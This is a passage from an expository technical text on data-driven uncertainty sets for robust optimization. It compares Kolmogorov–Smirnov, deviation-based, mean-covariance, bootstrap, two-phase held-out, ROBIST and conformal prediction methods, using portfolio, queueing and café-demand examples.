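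For a single quantity, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov set excludes the end of the range only once $\Gamma$ is below $\epsilon$. At $\alpha = 10\%$, this takes about 150 observations for $\epsilon = 10\%$ and 15,000 for $\epsilon = 1\%$, compared with 29 and 299 for the quantile box. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov band has the same width everywhere, so it gives little information about rare events. Bertsimas and colleagues also tried four related tests, including Anderson–Darling and Cramér–von Mises. In their simulations, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov version generally did as well or better, and it is easier to compute.

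Their second set for independent components replaces the standard deviation with two numbers, one for each direction. For a component with mean $\mu$, the forward deviation is

$$\sigma_f = \sup_{x>0} \sqrt{\frac{2}{x^2} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{x(u-\mu)}\big]},$$

and the backward deviation $\sigma_b$ is the same expression for $-u$. Both equal the standard deviation if the component is normal. Consider instead an asset that gains 0.22% with probability 95.5% and otherwise loses 4.58%. Its mean return is zero and its standard deviation is 1%. The forward deviation is also 1%, but the backward deviation is 1.86%, because the large moves are all losses.

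The set lets the mean vary within bounds set by a test and adds an egg-shaped region whose width in each direction is proportional to the matching deviation. Its support function is

$$\delta^*(v) = \sum_i m_i v_i + \sqrt{2\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}}\,\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2 v_i^2},$$

where $m_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the upper bound on the mean and the forward deviation if $v_i$ is positive, and the lower bound and the backward deviation if it is negative. At $\epsilon = 10\%$ the first square root is 2.15, the same multiplier as in the classical set for bounded independent errors. Solvers handle this form quickly. The set can include impossible values, such as negative sales, but the modeller can safely cut these off.

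Neither set is always smaller. In an example with one symmetric and one skewed component, both sets reflected the skew. With 100 observations, the set from the two deviations had the smaller area after the researchers cut off impossible values. With more data, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov set was smaller.

### Sets for components that move together

The independence assumption is often false. If the café records both quantities on the same days, it can estimate how they vary together. The most familiar summary is the mean and the covariance matrix. If both are known exactly, a quantity with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ exceeds $\sigma\sqrt{(1-\epsilon)/\epsilon}$ with probability at most $\epsilon$, whatever its distribution. At $\epsilon = 10\%$ the multiplier is 3, compared with 1.28 for a normal distribution. The worst case is a distribution with a tenth of its probability at $3\sigma$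 and the rest at $-\sigma/3$, and no test on means and covariances can exclude it.

In practice neither the mean nor the covariance is known. *Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement* (2021) describes estimates of mean returns as notoriously variable however often an analyst samples the prices, and warns that errors in both estimates make a portfolio perform far worse on new data than on old. A usable set must leave room for them. Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini (2003), in *Estimating the moments of a random vector with applications*, proved a bound on the distance between the sample mean and the true mean that does not depend on the number of components, and extended it to higher moments. Bertsimas and colleagues read this as a test with one threshold $\Gamma_1$ for the mean and another, $\Gamma_2$, for the covariance. The worst value at risk over its confidence region is

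$$\hat\mu \cdot v + \Gamma_1 \|v\| + \sqrt{\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}}\,\sqrt{v^T(\hat\Sigma + \Gamma_2 I)\,v},$$

with $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\Sigma$ the sample mean and covariance and $I$ the identity matrix. This expression is convex in $v$, so it can serve directly as the support function of a set. Nothing is lost to a convex substitute such as conditional value at risk.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization Under Moment Uncertainty with Application to Data-Driven Problems* (Delage and Ye, 2010) derives a different region for the same two quantities. It measures the error in the mean relative to the sample covariance, so a volatile component gets more room than a stable one, and it limits the spread only from above. The version that Bertsimas and colleagues turn into an uncertainty set also uses known limits on each component and leads to a linear matrix inequality, a type of constraint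 that solvers handled less well at the time.

The researchers capture skew and correlation together with a test based on what they call linear-convex ordering. For every weighted sum $a \cdot u$ and every cut-off $b$, it compares the average overshoot, $\mathbb{E}[\max(a\cdot u - b, 0)]$, under the candidate distribution with the average in the sample. It rejects the candidate if its average overshoot exceeds the sample's by too much for any $a$ and $b$, or if the average squared length of $u$ under the candidate is too small. There are infinitely many combinations of $a$ and $b$, but three linear programs can find the worst one. The solver repeats this search as it converges on a decision, and each linear program grows with the number of observations.

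| Set | Assumption | What the set reflects | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile box | None about dependence | Range of each component | Linear |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Independence, known range | Distribution of each component, including skew | Exponential terms, or a one-dimensional search per direction |
| Forward and backward deviations | Independence, bounded values | Mean and skew of each component | Second-order cone |
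| Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini | Bounded values | Mean and correlation | Second-order cone |
| Delage and Ye | Known range | Mean and correlation | Linear matrix inequality |
| Linear-convex ordering | None about dependence | Skew and correlation | Repeated linear programs |

Among the box and the last three sets, the set from linear-convex ordering had the smallest area on the same two-component example. It was also the only one of the four to show the skew.

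### Thresholds from the bootstrap

The published bounds behind the two mean-and-covariance regions do not rely on large-sample approximations, but they apply only above a minimum sample size and are far too cautious. For the mean, Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini's threshold, in the form that Bertsimas and colleagues use, is

$$\Gamma_1 = \frac{R}{\sqrt N}\left(2 + \sqrt{2\log\frac{2}{\alpha}}\right),$$

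where $R$ is the radius of a ball that contains every possible value. The threshold ignores how often values come anywhere near that radius. The researchers' example draws pairs of standard normal quantities and cuts them off at $R = 9.2$, although about 99% of such pairs lie within 3 of the centre.

The bootstrap estimates the threshold from the sample instead. The analyst draws $N$ observations from the sample at random, with replacement, and records the distance between the resample's mean and the sample's mean. After 10,000 repetitions, the analyst sets the threshold at the distance that only the tolerated share of resamples exceeds. The analyst does the same for the covariance.

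In the example with 100 observations and $\alpha = 10\%$, this reduced the mean threshold from 3.814 to 0.262 and the covariance threshold from 75.291 to 0.427. The first figure in each pair uses the whole 10% for one threshold. Dividing it between the two, as the theorem requires, gives 4.09 and 79.8. If the sample mean and covariance are exactly right, the uncertainty set for $\epsilon = 10\%$ shrinks from a disc of radius 30 to one of radius 3.85. The larger disc is useless because every possible value already lies within a radius of 9.2.

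In this example, the general-purpose thresholds for Delage and Ye's region do not exist at $N = 50{,}000$. With 100,000 observations, they allow the spread to be about five times the sample covariance. Bootstrap thresholds allow nearly the same multiple with ten observations and 1.45 times the sample covariance with 100.

The bootstrap is valid only in the limit of large samples. This hardly matters for the normal pairs, where the true 95% quantile of the error in the mean at $N = 100$ is 0.245, close to the bootstrap's 0.262. With rare losses, however, the bootstrap can fail badly. About a quarter of samples of 30 returns from the skewed asset above contain no loss, because $0.955^{30} \approx 0.25$. In such a sample every observation is a gain of 0.22%, so every resample has the same mean and zero variance. Both bootstrap thresholds are then zero, and the uncertainty set is a single point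 at which the asset cannot lose money. The procedure therefore fails at least 25% of the time, despite a nominal confidence of 90%. The general-purpose bound avoids this error only because it requires at least 64 observations at $\alpha = 10\%$ and so gives no set for a sample of 30.

### Ten assets with the same mean and variance

Bertsimas and colleagues compared the sets on a simulated market of ten independent assets. All ten have a mean return of zero and a standard deviation of 1%, and each return takes one of two values. The first asset is almost symmetric, with a 55% chance of gaining 0.91% and a 45% chance of losing 1.095%. The later assets gain less but more often, and their losses are larger. The tenth is the skewed asset already described.

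An investor who does not know any of this uses $N$ past returns to pick the portfolio with the best worst-case return over an uncertainty set, without borrowing or short sales. With $\epsilon = \alpha = 10\%$, that worst case guarantees the portfolio's 10% worst-case return, the level it falls below at most a tenth of the time. The researchers left out both sets that assume independence, since the investor could not know that it holds. They added a 2012 method by Calafiore and Monastero that does not use uncertainty sets.

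Returns in the table are in percent. For each $N$, the guarantee, the five-fold cross-validation estimate and the true value come from one simulated data set. The last column gives the average true value over 100 data sets.

| Method | $N$ | Guarantee | Cross-validation | True value | Average of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-convex ordering | 500 | −0.699 | −0.373 | −0.373 | −0.411 |
| Mean and covariance | 500 | −1.125 | −0.403 | −0.416 | −0.397 |
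| Calafiore–Monastero | 500 | −0.653 | −0.495 | −0.425 | −0.539 |
| Linear-convex ordering | 2,000 | −0.890 | −0.428 | −0.395 | −0.411 |
| Mean and covariance | 2,000 | −1.306 | −0.400 | −0.417 | −0.396 |
| Calafiore–Monastero | 2,000 | −0.739 | −0.426 | −0.549 | −0.451 |

With the box, all the money went into the first asset every time, so the result was −1.095 in every column. The box includes the case where all ten assets take their worst values together, so spreading the money brings no benefit, and the first asset has the mildest worst value.

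The mean-and-covariance set, in Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini's form, does not distinguish between the ten assets, so its portfolio held roughly equal amounts of each. The set from linear-convex ordering does capture the asymmetry, and its portfolio held slightly less of the most skewed assets. That portfolio still did a little worse on average, probably because the benefit of accounting for skew was smaller than the extra estimation error. The paper describes it as noticeably better with 2,000 returns, but its average in the table is unchanged, and only the Calafiore–Monastero average clearly improved.

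Shrinking the mean-and-covariance set by removing all returns outside the assets' known limits is valid, but it made the result much worse. The portfolio moved entirely into the first asset, as it did with the box, and its true 10% worst-case return fell from about −0.4% to −1.095%.

The guarantees in the table explain why. Before the cut, the best guarantee was −1.125%, for a nearly equal split. Afterwards, the first asset alone had a guarantee of −1.095%, since it can never lose more than that. No mixture could do better, because the smaller set still contained, almost exactly, the outcome in which all ten assets lose 1.095% together. Switching to the first asset improved the guarantee by 0.03 percentage points but lowered actual performance by about 0.7 points. With the true mean and covariance, an equal split would have had a better guarantee, −0.95%, so the allowance for estimation error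 caused the switch.

Delage and Ye's set, which also uses the known limits, led to the same one-asset portfolio. But Delage and Ye report that their framework produced better-performing portfolios on the daily returns of real assets, so this example does not show how well their method works in general.

### The wait of the tenth customer

The second experiment bounds a waiting time. Customers join a queue with one server. Let $y_l$ be the service time of customer $l$ and $t_l$ the gap between the arrivals of customers $l-1$ and $l$. If the queue starts empty, customer $n$ waits

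$$W_n = \max\left(0,\ \max_{1 \le j < n}\left\{\sum_{l=j}^{n-1} y_l - \sum_{l=j+1}^{n} t_l\right\}\right).$$

Each sum compares the work that arrived from customer $j$ onward with the time available to do it. The tenth customer's wait depends on nine such sums. A bound on $W_{10}$ must hold for all nine, so the total violation level has to be divided among them.

Bertsimas and colleagues used the set from forward and backward deviations, because service times and gaps are independent in their model. They bounded the median wait, which means $\epsilon = 50\%$, and repeated the calculation on 100 simulated data sets of 10,000 observations:

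| Bound on the median wait | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of $\epsilon$ | 34.6 | 0.4 |
| Optimized shares | 25.8 | 0.3 |
| Optimized shares, shorter look-back | 14.4 | 1.2 |
| Kingman's bound | 55.1 | 8.7 |

The first version gives each sum a violation level of 5%. The second chooses each sum's share of the total violation level to make the bound as low as possible, giving more to the long sums, which can produce long waits, and almost nothing to the short ones. This is valid because the deviation sets, like the chi-squared sets, hold for all values of $\epsilon$ at once. The third version uses the data to limit how far back the maximum extends, since customers who left before the queue was last empty do not affect the wait.

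Kingman's 1962 bound on the average wait uses only means and variances, and by Markov's inequality, doubling it gives a bound on the median. The formula divides by the difference between the mean time between arrivals and the mean service time. The true difference is only about 0.34, and an estimate from 10,000 observations has a standard error of about 0.05, so the bound varies widely from one data set to the next.

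(The manuscript describes the service times as Pareto and the gaps as exponential, with means of 3.029 and 3.372. The distributions must be the other way round. A Pareto variable with parameter 1.1, capped at 15, has mean 3.372, and if service took that long on average the server could not keep up.)

Beating Kingman's bound is a modest achievement because that bound covers queues that have been running for any length of time, whereas the new bounds are for the tenth customer after an empty start. The researchers also acknowledge that specialists have extremely accurate methods for this queue. They aimed to show that a data-driven set can replace the original one in an existing robust model. The improvement from 34.6 to 25.8 is more informative because it comes only from changing the shares of $\epsilon$, with the same data and test.

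### Choosing among several sets

A modeller with joint samples could use any of four or five of these sets, but their intersection can be too small. In the earlier example of two cafés with independent breakdowns and $\epsilon = 15\%$, the value at risk is 1 for each café but 4 for the total. The set that allows up to 3 breakdowns at the first café and up to 1 at the second is large enough, and so is the set with these limits swapped. Their intersection allows at most 1 at each café, or 2 in total, but the true total exceeds 2 in 19% of weeks, more than the allowed 15%. Removing only impossible values from a set does not cause this problem.

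Another way to choose a set is to solve the problem with each one and keep the one with the best guarantee. In the portfolio experiment with 500 returns, the mean-and-covariance set had the best average performance but the worst guarantee, below even the box's, so this method would not have chosen it.

Bertsimas and colleagues recommend using held-out data to choose the set instead. The modeller builds every candidate set from one half of the sample, solves the problem with each, and compares the decisions on the other half. They state in their preprint that the chosen set keeps its guarantee with confidence at least $1-\alpha$, because the two halves are independent.

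This argument does not work. Independence makes the comparison of the decisions fair, but it does not affect which sets are valid, because the first half of the data already determines that. If one of the $K$ sets is too small, the comparison may well select it. The chance of choosing an invalid set can be as high as $K\alpha$, but no higher, which is the same risk an analyst takes by picking among several violation levels after seeing the data. For four sets at $\alpha = 10\%$, the confidence could be as low as 60%.

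An artificial example reaches this limit. Ten rules all depend on the same digit, such as the last digit of the first sales figure, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. Rule 0 is to order no milk if the digit is 0 and 120 litres otherwise, rule 1 is the same for the digit 1, and so on. Each rule gives a safe order 90% of the time. But whatever the digit is, one of the ten rules gives an order of zero, and choosing the rule with the lowest milk cost always selects that one, however large the held-out half is.

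In practice, sets built from the same data tend to fail on the same samples, which keeps the failure probability closer to $\alpha$. The criterion for comparing sets also matters, since counting shortages on the held-out days would rule out the empty order. In the portfolio problem, the held-out measure is the 10% worst-case return, so an overly optimistic set has no advantage.

To get the full guarantee, a modeller can build each of the $K$ sets at level $\alpha/K$, which makes them all valid together with confidence $1-\alpha$. Alternatively, the modeller can use half of the data to choose the type of set and build the set from only the other half. The choice is then independent of the data used to build the final set, so the original confidence level applies without correction.

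Both remedies use up data. When the sample is only moderately large, Bertsimas and colleagues suggest $k$-fold cross-validation, which holds out each part of the sample in turn and then builds the chosen set from all the data. They say they cannot prove a guarantee for it. In the portfolio experiment, cross-validation did not choose the box, which was the only seriously bad choice, but it was less reliable between close competitors. With 500 returns, it ranked linear-convex ordering first, which was correct for that data set. With 2,000, it ranked the mean-and-covariance set first, although linear-convex ordering was better by 0.02 percentage points.

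They also suggest tuning $\epsilon$ and $\alpha$ in the same way when the application does not determine their values. This can improve performance, but an $\alpha$ chosen because it did well on the data only controls the size of the set, and $1-\alpha$ is no longer the confidence level of the result.

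## Setting the size of a set with held-out data

Held-out data can set the size of an uncertainty set without weakening the guarantee if the analyst fixes the shape of the set first and follows a fixed rule for its size. Hong and colleagues learn the shape from one part of the sample (Phase 1) and set the radius from the rest (Phase 2). With confidence $1-\alpha$, a new $u$ then falls inside the set with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. The procedure assumes only that all samples are independent draws from the distribution of $u$.

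### Reducing each day to one number

Suppose the café records milk and pastry sales on the same days. In Phase 1, it finds averages of 50 litres and 80 pastries, standard deviations of 6 and 10, and no correlation. An ellipse around the averages is a natural shape, and the distance of any day $u = (u_1, u_2)$ from its centre is

$$t(u) = \sqrt{\left(\frac{u_1-50}{6}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{u_2-80}{10}\right)^2}.$$

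A day with sales of 59 litres and 90 pastries has $t = \sqrt{2.25 + 1} \approx 1.8$. In Phase 2, the café computes $t$ for each of 200 held-out days, sorts the results and takes the 196th smallest as the radius $s$. If that value is 2.7, the uncertainty set contains every $u$ with $t(u) \le 2.7$, and ranges from about 34 to 66 litres and from 53 to 107 pastries.

Now let the café choose a fridge that must hold a day's demand, with each pastry taking up 0.8 litres of space. The largest demand for space in the set is

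$$50 + 0.8 \times 80 + 2.7\sqrt{6^2 + (0.8 \times 10)^2} = 141 \text{ litres}.$$

The same method works for any shape that a function $t$ can describe. For an ellipsoid with centre $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, $t(u)$ is the square root of $(u-\mu)^T\Sigma^{-1}(u-\mu)$. (Hong and colleagues omit the root, which does not change the ranking.) For a polytope, a region with flat sides $a_i \cdot u \le b_i$, they pick a point $\mu$ inside it and use

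$$t(u) = \max_i \frac{a_i\cdot(u-\mu)}{b_i - a_i\cdot\mu}.$$

This equals 1 on the boundary, so changing $s$ shrinks or stretches the polytope around $\mu$. Shapes can also be combined by taking the smallest of their $t$ values for a union or the largest for an intersection. Unions suit clustered data, such as data from weekdays and weekends, and a solver handles them by imposing the constraint on each piece separately.

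### Why the 196th value

Let $n$ be the number of held-out points. The radius is the $r$-th smallest value of $t$, where $r$ is the smallest rank that satisfies

$$\sum_{k=0}^{r-1}\binom{n}{k}(1-\epsilon)^k\,\epsilon^{\,n-k} \ \ge\ 1-\alpha.$$

The proof counts observations, as it does for the quantile box. For a fixed shape, let $q$ be the $1-\epsilon$ quantile of $t(u)$. The set is large enough whenever its radius is at least $q$. The $r$-th smallest held-out value is below $q$ only if at least $r$ of the values are, and each is below $q$ independently with probability at most $1-\epsilon$. The sum is therefore a lower bound on the probability that the radius is large enough. This bound holds for every shape Phase 1 could produce, so it holds for the whole procedure.

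With 200 points and $\epsilon = \alpha = 5\%$, the 196th value is too small only if at most four of the 200 lie at or beyond $q$, which has a probability of 2.6%. For the 195th value, the probability is 6.2%, which exceeds $\alpha$, so $r = 196$.

With too few points, even the largest value does not give the required confidence. All $n$ values fall short of $q$ with probability $(1-\epsilon)^n$, and this must be at most $\alpha$:

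$$n \ge \frac{\log \alpha}{\log(1-\epsilon)}.$$

For $\epsilon = \alpha = 5\%$ the minimum is 59 points. Lowering $\epsilon$ to 1% raises it to 299, and lowering $\alpha$ to 1% as well raises it to 459. Increasing the confidence therefore takes fairly little extra data, but guarding against rare failures takes a lot. At $\epsilon = 0.1\%$ and $\alpha = 5\%$, the minimum is 2,995.

The number of components of $u$ does not appear in these formulas because Phase 2 uses $u$ only through the single number $t(u)$. At $\epsilon = \alpha = 10\%$, Phase 2 needs 22 observations for any number of components, while the quantile box needed 528 for ten components.

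Independence matters because the café may learn little about the next season from 200 consecutive days in this one. *End-to-End Learning of Correlated Operating Reserve Requirements in Security-Constrained Economic Dispatch* (2026), a recent paper on electricity grids, learns the shape of a set for reserve power and then sets its radius on separate data, using a related rule from conformal prediction. It cautions that a rigorous guarantee for time series requires calibration on blocks of data.

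### How much the set actually covers

The true coverage of the set depends on the held-out sample. If $t(u)$ has a continuous distribution, coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters $r$ and $n-r+1$, whatever the distribution of $u$. The reason is that the probability of a value of $t$ below a random draw is itself uniform between 0 and 1, so the coverage behaves like the $r$-th smallest of $n$ uniform draws. Its average is $r/(n+1)$. For $\epsilon = \alpha = 5\%$, this gives:

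| Held-out points | Rank | Average coverage | Range for the middle 90% of samples | Confidence achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 59 | 98.3% | 95.0–99.9% | 95.2% |
| 92 | 92 | 98.9% | 96.8–99.9% | 99.1% |
| 93 | 92 | 97.9% | 95.0–99.6% | 95.0% |
| 200 | 196 | 97.5% | 95.5–99.0% | 97.4% |
| 1,000 | 962 | 96.1% | 95.0–97.1% | 95.6% |

More held-out data bring the coverage closer to 95%, but not steadily. From 59 to 92 points, the rule always picks the largest value, so each extra point tends to make the set bigger. With 93 points, the café can discard the largest value. In an appendix, Hong and colleagues list 59, 93, 124, 153 and 181 as the first sizes at which the confidence comes closest to 95%. A café with 200 held-out days would do better to keep 181 and move the other 19 to Phase 1.

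### A poor shape is safe but wasteful

The proof does not require the shape to fit the data. Suppose the café skips Phase 1 and guesses that typical sales are 80 litres and 130 pastries, keeping the same standard deviations. If demand is in fact normal and centred on 50 litres and 80 pastries, the radius has to grow to about 9.1 before the ellipse covers enough days. The set is still valid, but the café would need a fridge of about 275 litres.

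In their tests of Phase 1, Hong and colleagues minimized a cost, so a lower number is better. On data from two overlapping clusters, a union of two ellipsoids gave an average cost of −961, compared with −941 for a single ellipsoid. The difference between methods was larger in a problem with 1,100 uncertain quantities that depended on only 11 underlying ones. With 60 observations for Phase 1, an ellipsoid based on the 1,100 separate variances gave −1,039, while first reducing the data to 11 dimensions with principal component analysis gave −1,189. They recommend estimating a full covariance matrix only when Phase 1 has more observations than $u$ has components.

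They generally aim for a set with a small volume, but warn that volume is only a rough guide to the cost of the decision. For example, if the café guesses too low, at 20 litres and 30 pastries, the radius again grows to about 9.1 and the ellipse has 11 times the area of the well-fitted one. But the café then needs a fridge of only 135 litres instead of 141. This is because the larger ellipse extends mostly toward low sales, which cannot overfill a fridge, and its upper edge happens to be almost parallel to the line along which the fridge is exactly full.

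### Rebuilding the set around a first decision

Hong and colleagues obtain this benefit on purpose by shaping the set around the constraint. They first build an ordinary set just large enough to cover a share $1-\epsilon$ of the Phase 1 data, and solve the robust problem to get a first decision $x_0$. They then replace the set with

$$\{u : f(u,x_0) \le s\},$$

choose $s$ from the held-out data by the ranked-value rule with $t(u) = f(u, x_0)$, and solve the problem again. If there are several constraints $f_j$, they use the largest of $f_j(u,x_0)/k_j$, where the positive numbers $k_j$ put the constraints on a common scale.

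The guarantee still holds because the first decision, $x_0$, depends only on Phase 1 data, and so does the shape of the new set. This is true even if $x_0$ violates the constraint too often. When $s \le 0$, $x_0$ satisfies the constraint throughout the new set, so the second decision's objective value is at least as good as the first's. When $s > 0$, it may be worse.

To rebuild the set for the fridge, the café ranks the 200 held-out days by the space they needed and uses the 196th value. If demand is normally distributed, this is typically about 134 litres. The original 141-litre fridge would overflow on 0.35% of days, far below the permitted 5%. A café that knew the distribution exactly could manage with about 130 litres.

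When there is a single linear constraint $u \cdot x \le b$ with a fixed limit $b$, the rebuilt set is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so only multiples of $x_0$ satisfy the constraint throughout the set. The second step can then scale a portfolio up or down, for example, but cannot change its mix. If $b$ is also uncertain, the second step cannot even rescale, although dividing the constraint by $b$ avoids this when $b$ is positive.

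### Comparisons with other methods

Hong and colleagues tested both versions on simulated problems with $\epsilon = \alpha = 5\%$, mostly using 1,000 data sets per problem. The simplest problem has one linear constraint with normally distributed coefficients. The table gives the average cost and, in brackets, the share of data sets for which the decision failed more than 5% of the time. That share should be at most about 5%.

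| Method | 11 decisions, 120 samples | 100 decisions, 120 samples | 100 decisions, 2,331 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid | −1,189.3 (0%) | −832.1 (0%) | −1,168.4 (0%) |
| Rebuilt set | −1,194.9 (4.8%) | −1,112.1 (4.1%) | −1,194.8 (5.1%) |
| Scenario sampling | −1,196.6 (95.7%) | no finite solution | −1,194.1 (3.9%) |
| FAST | −1,193.5 (4.3%) | no finite solution | −1,193.9 (5.2%) |
| Ambiguity set from moments | −1,187.4 (0%) | −1,193.2 (100%) | −1,175.5 (0%) |
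| Bound with known mean and covariance | −1,195.1 (0%) | −1,193.0 (0%) | −1,193.0 (0%) |
| True optimum | −1,196.7 | −1,195.3 | −1,195.3 |

Scenario sampling is the Campi–Garatti method. Its low cost in the first column doesn't count in its favor, because almost all of its decisions broke the 5% limit. Its guarantee requires 336 samples with 11 decision variables and 2,331 with 100. FAST, a variant that needs fewer samples, moves the scenario decision toward one known to be safe until it satisfies a second batch of samples. The results for the moment-based ambiguity set with 100 decision variables come from only 30 data sets, because each problem took so long to solve. Another competing method used an ambiguity set based on relative entropy, which became so large that the resulting decision was always to do nothing.

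The plain ellipsoid was very conservative. With 11 decisions and 120 samples, its decisions failed on about one draw in 75,000. Rebuilding raised the failure rate to 1.64%, the rate the Beta distribution predicts. With 60 held-out points, the rule picks the largest value, so a new $u$ falls outside the set with an average probability of $1/61$. For a single linear constraint, the rebuilt decision fails only when $u$ falls outside the set.

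Rebuilding did not always give the best result. With 15 constraints, normal coefficients and 336 samples, its average cost was −8,030, higher than scenario sampling (−9,131) and FAST (−9,082). When the coefficients were bounded, rebuilding had the lowest average cost at −1,911, compared with −1,882 for scenario sampling and −361 for a classical bound that used only the known limits. The case for the two-phase method is strongest when there are many decisions and few samples, because the other methods then often gave invalid decisions or none at all.

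### Testing the decision instead of the set

In *ROBIST*, Starreveld, Jin and colleagues (2024) test the finished decision instead of using an uncertainty set. This works even when the constraint is not concave in $u$, because the test only checks whether the decision satisfies the constraint at each sampled value. However, the guarantee covers only the tested decision. A café with a valid uncertainty set, by contrast, can find a new order without further testing whenever prices change.

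Their algorithm splits the data into three parts. It starts with one scenario (one possible value of $u$) and finds the best decision for it. If that decision fails too often on the first part of the data, the algorithm adds one of the violated scenarios and solves again. If the decision looks safer than necessary, it removes a scenario. Occasionally it does the opposite at random to avoid getting stuck. After many rounds, it scores all the decisions on the second part and keeps the best one that appears to meet the target.

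The score is a lower bound on the probability that the decision holds. If it holds for a share $p$ of $N$ test points, the bound is

$$\gamma = \max\left\{p - \sqrt{p(1-p)\,\frac{\chi^2_{1,\,1-\alpha}}{N}},\ 0\right\}.$$

This is the lower end of a chi-squared confidence region for two outcomes, success and failure, so it again does not depend on the dimension of $u$. The paper's example maximizes $x_1 + x_2$ with neither variable above 1, while requiring $u_1x_1 + u_2x_2 \le 1$ with probability at least 90%. Both uncertain quantities are uniform between −1 and 1, and $\alpha$ is 1%. The first decision, $(1, 1)$, satisfies the constraint for 87 of 100 points, which gives $\gamma = 0.78$. Adding one violated scenario leads to $(0.4, 1)$, which satisfies it for 97 points and gives $\gamma = 0.93$.

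The third part of the data is needed because the winner among many candidates probably scored well partly by luck. Testing only the winner on fresh data removes this bias. Starreveld and colleagues also considered widening the region so that the bounds would hold for all candidates at once, but found this too cautious in practice. The final bound can still fall below the target, in which case the decision does not have the desired guarantee.

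Unlike the ranked-value rule, this bound is valid only in the limit of large samples, as they acknowledge. In the example, a decision must hold for at least 96 of 100 test points to get a bound of 90%. A decision that holds only 90% of the time has a 2.4% chance of reaching that threshold, rather than the nominal 1%. If a decision holds for every test point, the formula gives $\gamma = 1$, as though failure were impossible. This defect comes from the modified chi-squared distance. An exact binomial bound would fix both problems without extra data.

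ROBIST's main advantage is speed. An earlier method by Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog, which divides the space of possible $u$ into cells, needed a million samples and 200 seconds for a problem with five uncertain quantities. ROBIST needed 1,000 samples and 3 seconds, and found a slightly better decision. In a production-planning problem with 15 machines and 30 products, ROBIST finished in 130 seconds, while FAST took 3,130 seconds and three other scenario methods did not finish within ten hours.

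On the smallest version of that problem, with 5 machines and 10 products, ROBIST guaranteed a profit of 455.3, which was less than three of the four other methods guaranteed. The comparison also favors ROBIST, because an exact guarantee at the settings used, $\epsilon = 1\%$ and $\alpha = 10^{-9}$, requires at least 2,062 test points even if the decision passes every test, and ROBIST used 1,000. Its plan still did about as well as the others on a million new draws.

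Starreveld and colleagues also tried the market of ten assets with equal means and variances. With 500 past returns, their portfolios had an average 10% worst-case return of +0.19%, compared with about −0.4% for the best uncertainty sets. They did this by putting all the money into the ninth or tenth asset. Both assets lose money less than a tenth of the time, so this measure does not reflect their large losses. The researchers call these portfolios "arguably risky" and suggest using conditional value at risk instead.

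## Sets that change with each new forecast

The uncertainty sets described so far stay the same from one day to the next. A café that uses the weather to forecast demand can do better, because it only has to guard against the error in its forecast, which usually varies less than demand itself. Conformal prediction builds a set around each new forecast and fixes its size by ranking past errors on held-out data.

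### From a score to a set

Let $z$ be the context, meaning what the café knows in the evening, such as the weather forecast and the day of the week. Any model may turn this into a forecast $\hat f(z)$ of tomorrow's demand. Split conformal prediction, the most common version, then works as follows:

1. Choose a score $s(z,u)$ that grows as the outcome $u$ departs from the forecast, such as $|u - \hat f(z)|$. Fit the model and the score without using the held-out data.
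2. Compute the score of each of the $n$ held-out cases and sort the results.
3. Take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold $\hat q$, where $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\epsilon)$ rounded up.
4. For a new context $z$, use the set $U(z) = \{u : s(z,u) \le \hat q\}$.

With 200 held-out days and $\epsilon = 5\%$, $k$ is 191. If the 191st smallest error is 7 litres, a forecast of 58 litres gives a set from 51 to 65, and a forecast of 44 gives a set from 37 to 51.

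The set $U(z)$ contains $u$ with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, taken over the held-out sample and the new case together. This guarantee requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, as are cards dealt from a shuffled pack, but consecutive days in a season of rising demand are not. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 201 ranks, so it is no larger than the 191st held-out score with probability at least 191/201, or 95.02%.

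*Conformal Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (Johnstone and Cox, 2021) describes the method as repeated test inversion. For each candidate value of tomorrow's demand, the method tests the hypothesis that it is the true value, and keeps the candidates that the test does not reject. The original "full" version adds each candidate to the data and refits the model for each one, while the split version fits the model only once.

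### One probability instead of two

The ranked-value rule for a fixed set used the 196th of 200 values, which gives 95% confidence that the set covers at least 95% of new cases. The 191st value gives 95% coverage only on average. With the 191st value, if the scores are independent and continuous, about 45% of held-out samples give a set that covers less than 95% of new days, and 5% give one that covers less than 92.3%.

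The average is the relevant figure for a café that recalibrates for every decision, because it combines the risk of a bad sample with the risk of a bad day. A café that sets its threshold once and uses it all year has more reason to choose the 196th value, because one unlucky sample would affect every order. Conformal prediction also needs less data. At $\epsilon = 5\%$, it needs 19 held-out points to give a finite threshold, instead of 59.

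### Good on average, poor on hot days

Both guarantees also average over contexts. Suppose one day in ten is hot. On other days the forecast is never off by more than 7 litres, but on hot days it is off by more than that half the time. A margin of 7 litres then covers 100% of ordinary days and 50% of hot ones, or 95% of all days. The set is valid, but the café runs a high risk of a shortage on hot days.

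A better score can reduce the problem. Sun, Liu and Li (2023), in *Predict-then-Calibrate*, fit a second model $\hat h(z)$ that predicts how large the error will be, and score each error by dividing it by that prediction. If $\hat h$ is 4 litres on ordinary days and 15 on hot ones, a threshold of 1.2 gives margins of 4.8 and 18 litres. For several uncertain quantities, they build either a box in the same way or an ellipsoid whose overall size changes with the context. The final ranking ensures average coverage even if $\hat h$ is wrong, but coverage on hot days then depends on how wrong $\hat h$ is.

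The café could also rank the errors from hot days separately, a method known as Mondrian conformal prediction. This gives an exact guarantee for each group, averaged over the days within it, but each group needs enough data. With 20 hot days among the 200, the threshold for hot days is the largest of their 20 errors, and with 18 there would be no finite threshold.

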